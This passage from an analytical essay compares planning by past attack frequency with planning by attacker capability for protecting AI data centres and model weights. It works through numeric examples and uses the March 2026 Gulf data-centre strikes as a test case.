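Patient attackers also distort the record of past attacks. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Such an attacker strikes rarely and usually succeeds, so the defender should expect a long quiet period followed by a serious loss. A state with a way into an AI company might also hold back if using that access would probably reveal it, and wait until the company has a model worth losing that access for. Thiergart and colleagues expect that moment to come when AI can do most of the work of AI research, because states will then have strong incentives to acquire the models or stop rivals from having them.

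This last argument is plausible but hard to test. Suppose an analyst thinks a certain state is equally likely to be waiting or to have no interest. Either way, the analyst would expect silence for now, so another quiet year leaves the odds even. The argument is a good reason not to treat silence as proof of safety, but by itself it isn't evidence that anyone is waiting.

### What counting still offers

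Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 paper by the risk analyst Ezell and colleagues. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both answers are sound, but showing that a formula can fail doesn't show how often it fails, or that a planner will do better without it.

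They also cite an evaluation of an American military system for forecasting crises. A simple model based on each country's recent past could get close to the developers' target of 80 percent accuracy, but it misses every new conflict. A yearly forecast that nobody will bomb a data centre has the same weakness, even though it was right almost every year until 2026.

Brown and Cox add that expert judgements about political events and conflicts tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. If they are right, that is a reason not to replace frequencies with expert probabilities of attack. It is a weaker objection to RAND's scores, because it is easier to judge whether a technique works than whether a government will decide to use it.

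The case for planning by past frequency is strongest for attackers who don't adapt much. A crowd that marches on the nearest data centre hasn't compared its defences with those of other sites, and an employee with a grievance usually targets their own employer. Such attackers are also common enough to leave a record.

Capability alone also gives no basis for spending. Suppose a company can afford one of two measures. A better perimeter would cut an arsonist's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent, and a successful fire would cost $500 million. Tighter control of its weights would cut a state's chance of stealing them from 50 to 40 percent, and a theft would cost $5 billion. Both attackers are clearly capable, so capability doesn't settle the choice. If arsonists try once every 100 years, the perimeter saves

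$$0.01 \times 0.4 \times \$500 \text{ million} = \$2 \text{ million a year}$$

Protecting the weights saves $500 million per attempt by a state, so it is the better purchase if states try more than once every 250 years. The company still doesn't know how often states will try, but it can now ask its experts the narrower question of whether the rate is above that threshold, and they may agree that it is well above or well below.

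There are also ways to combine the two methods. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) uses *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the defender works out what the attacker would choose, but treats the attacker's knowledge and aims as uncertain. Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows how this works. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The attacker may also be able to find out in advance whether plan B would work, and would switch to plan A if not. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

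| Defence | Attacker can't check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| All on plan B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split between both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender estimates the probability that the attacker can check. Splitting the defence is better if that probability is above 62.5 percent. Brown and Cox prefer to avoid this estimate and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that means splitting, which has an expected loss of at most 144,000 lives, compared with up to 180,000 without splitting. Their rule is safer when nobody has any idea what the attacker can learn, but it can waste money on unlikely cases when the defender does have some idea.

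Better incident reporting would help everyone who needs to estimate how often attacks happen. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. All three compliance schemes they sketch for AI developers would require companies to report incidents.

### The March 2026 strikes as a test

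Suppose an owner of ten data centres in the Gulf had asked in 2025 about the risk of a military strike like the ones that hit Amazon's sites in March 2026.

A simple frequency estimate would have been far too reassuring. If the world had 5,000 large data centres over the previous ten years, that makes 50,000 site-years. There was at least one earlier case, as Microsoft reported that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022. One event gives a rate of 0.2 per 10,000 site-years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the owner would lose a site in the coming year.

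A more careful analyst would have treated war separately. Drones and missiles had hit Saudi oil plants in 2019 and a fuel depot in Abu Dhabi in 2022, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025. If the chance of a war in the Gulf is 10 percent a year, and the chance that any given site is hit during one is 5 percent, the rate is 50 per 10,000 site-years, 250 times higher. Both percentages are invented, and they are much easier to choose after the event than before. But the calculation would have correctly ranked the Gulf above most other places.

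Planning by attacker capability would have given a clearer warning of what was possible than planning by past frequency. Iran obviously had drones that could reach the Emirates. In 2024 RAND had suggested that foreign militaries might attack frontier models if the models gained strategic importance. However, its study covered theft, and its security levels weren't designed to keep a site running after an explosion. The sites that Iran hit also had no known frontier models, so Iran probably didn't attack them for the reason RAND gave. A nuclear-style design basis threat might have excluded the strikes as acts of a foreign military.

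A list based on capability would also have included data centres in Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and much of eastern Europe, since hostile states could reach those too, so it would have given an owner no reason to act in the Gulf first. Any test that uses only a year with an attack also favours the method that warns more often. In most earlier years, the frequency estimate would have been right and the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

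Neither method would have predicted the date, but an owner could still have asked how customers would cope if a whole region failed. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of planning, which they call resilience. It would have helped in the Gulf, where the customers who lost data were those who had left it in the damaged region.

### Which decisions each method serves

Insurance depends most on frequencies, because insurers need a rate and an average loss to set a premium. War is the exception, since one war can produce many claims at once. Brown and Cox argue that government-backed terrorism insurance in the United States shields infrastructure owners from losses, gives them less reason to invest in resilience, and may therefore create more attractive targets.

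Planners need both methods to decide how many guards a site should have. They can use the site's own logs of trespassers and false alarms to work out how many it needs on an ordinary night. But the number needed to hold off an armed group depends on the size of the group, which planners can't get from the logs or from a rate of one assault every 2,000 years. They have to decide whether to prepare for two attackers or for eight, the number who attacked Pelindaba.

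Owners choose a site for decades, so an attack rate from the last ten years is only a starting point. An owner comparing countries should consider the chance of war in each and what a hostile neighbour could reach. Within a peaceful country, local records of arson and protest are more useful, because most sites there are about equally exposed to a foreign military. Attack frequencies can also help an owner decide how far apart to put two sites that back each other up, since attacks in one war or campaign tend to cluster.

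Plans to protect weights have to be based mainly on what attackers are capable of, because the public record has no confirmed theft, a theft cannot be undone, and the strongest protections take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch on level 5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they start the slow work before any incident justifies it. The record is more useful for deciding what to do first. Nearly all the known losses of weights and designs involved people with authorised access, which is a reason to reduce the number of people who can copy a model before preparing for a billion-dollar operation by a state.
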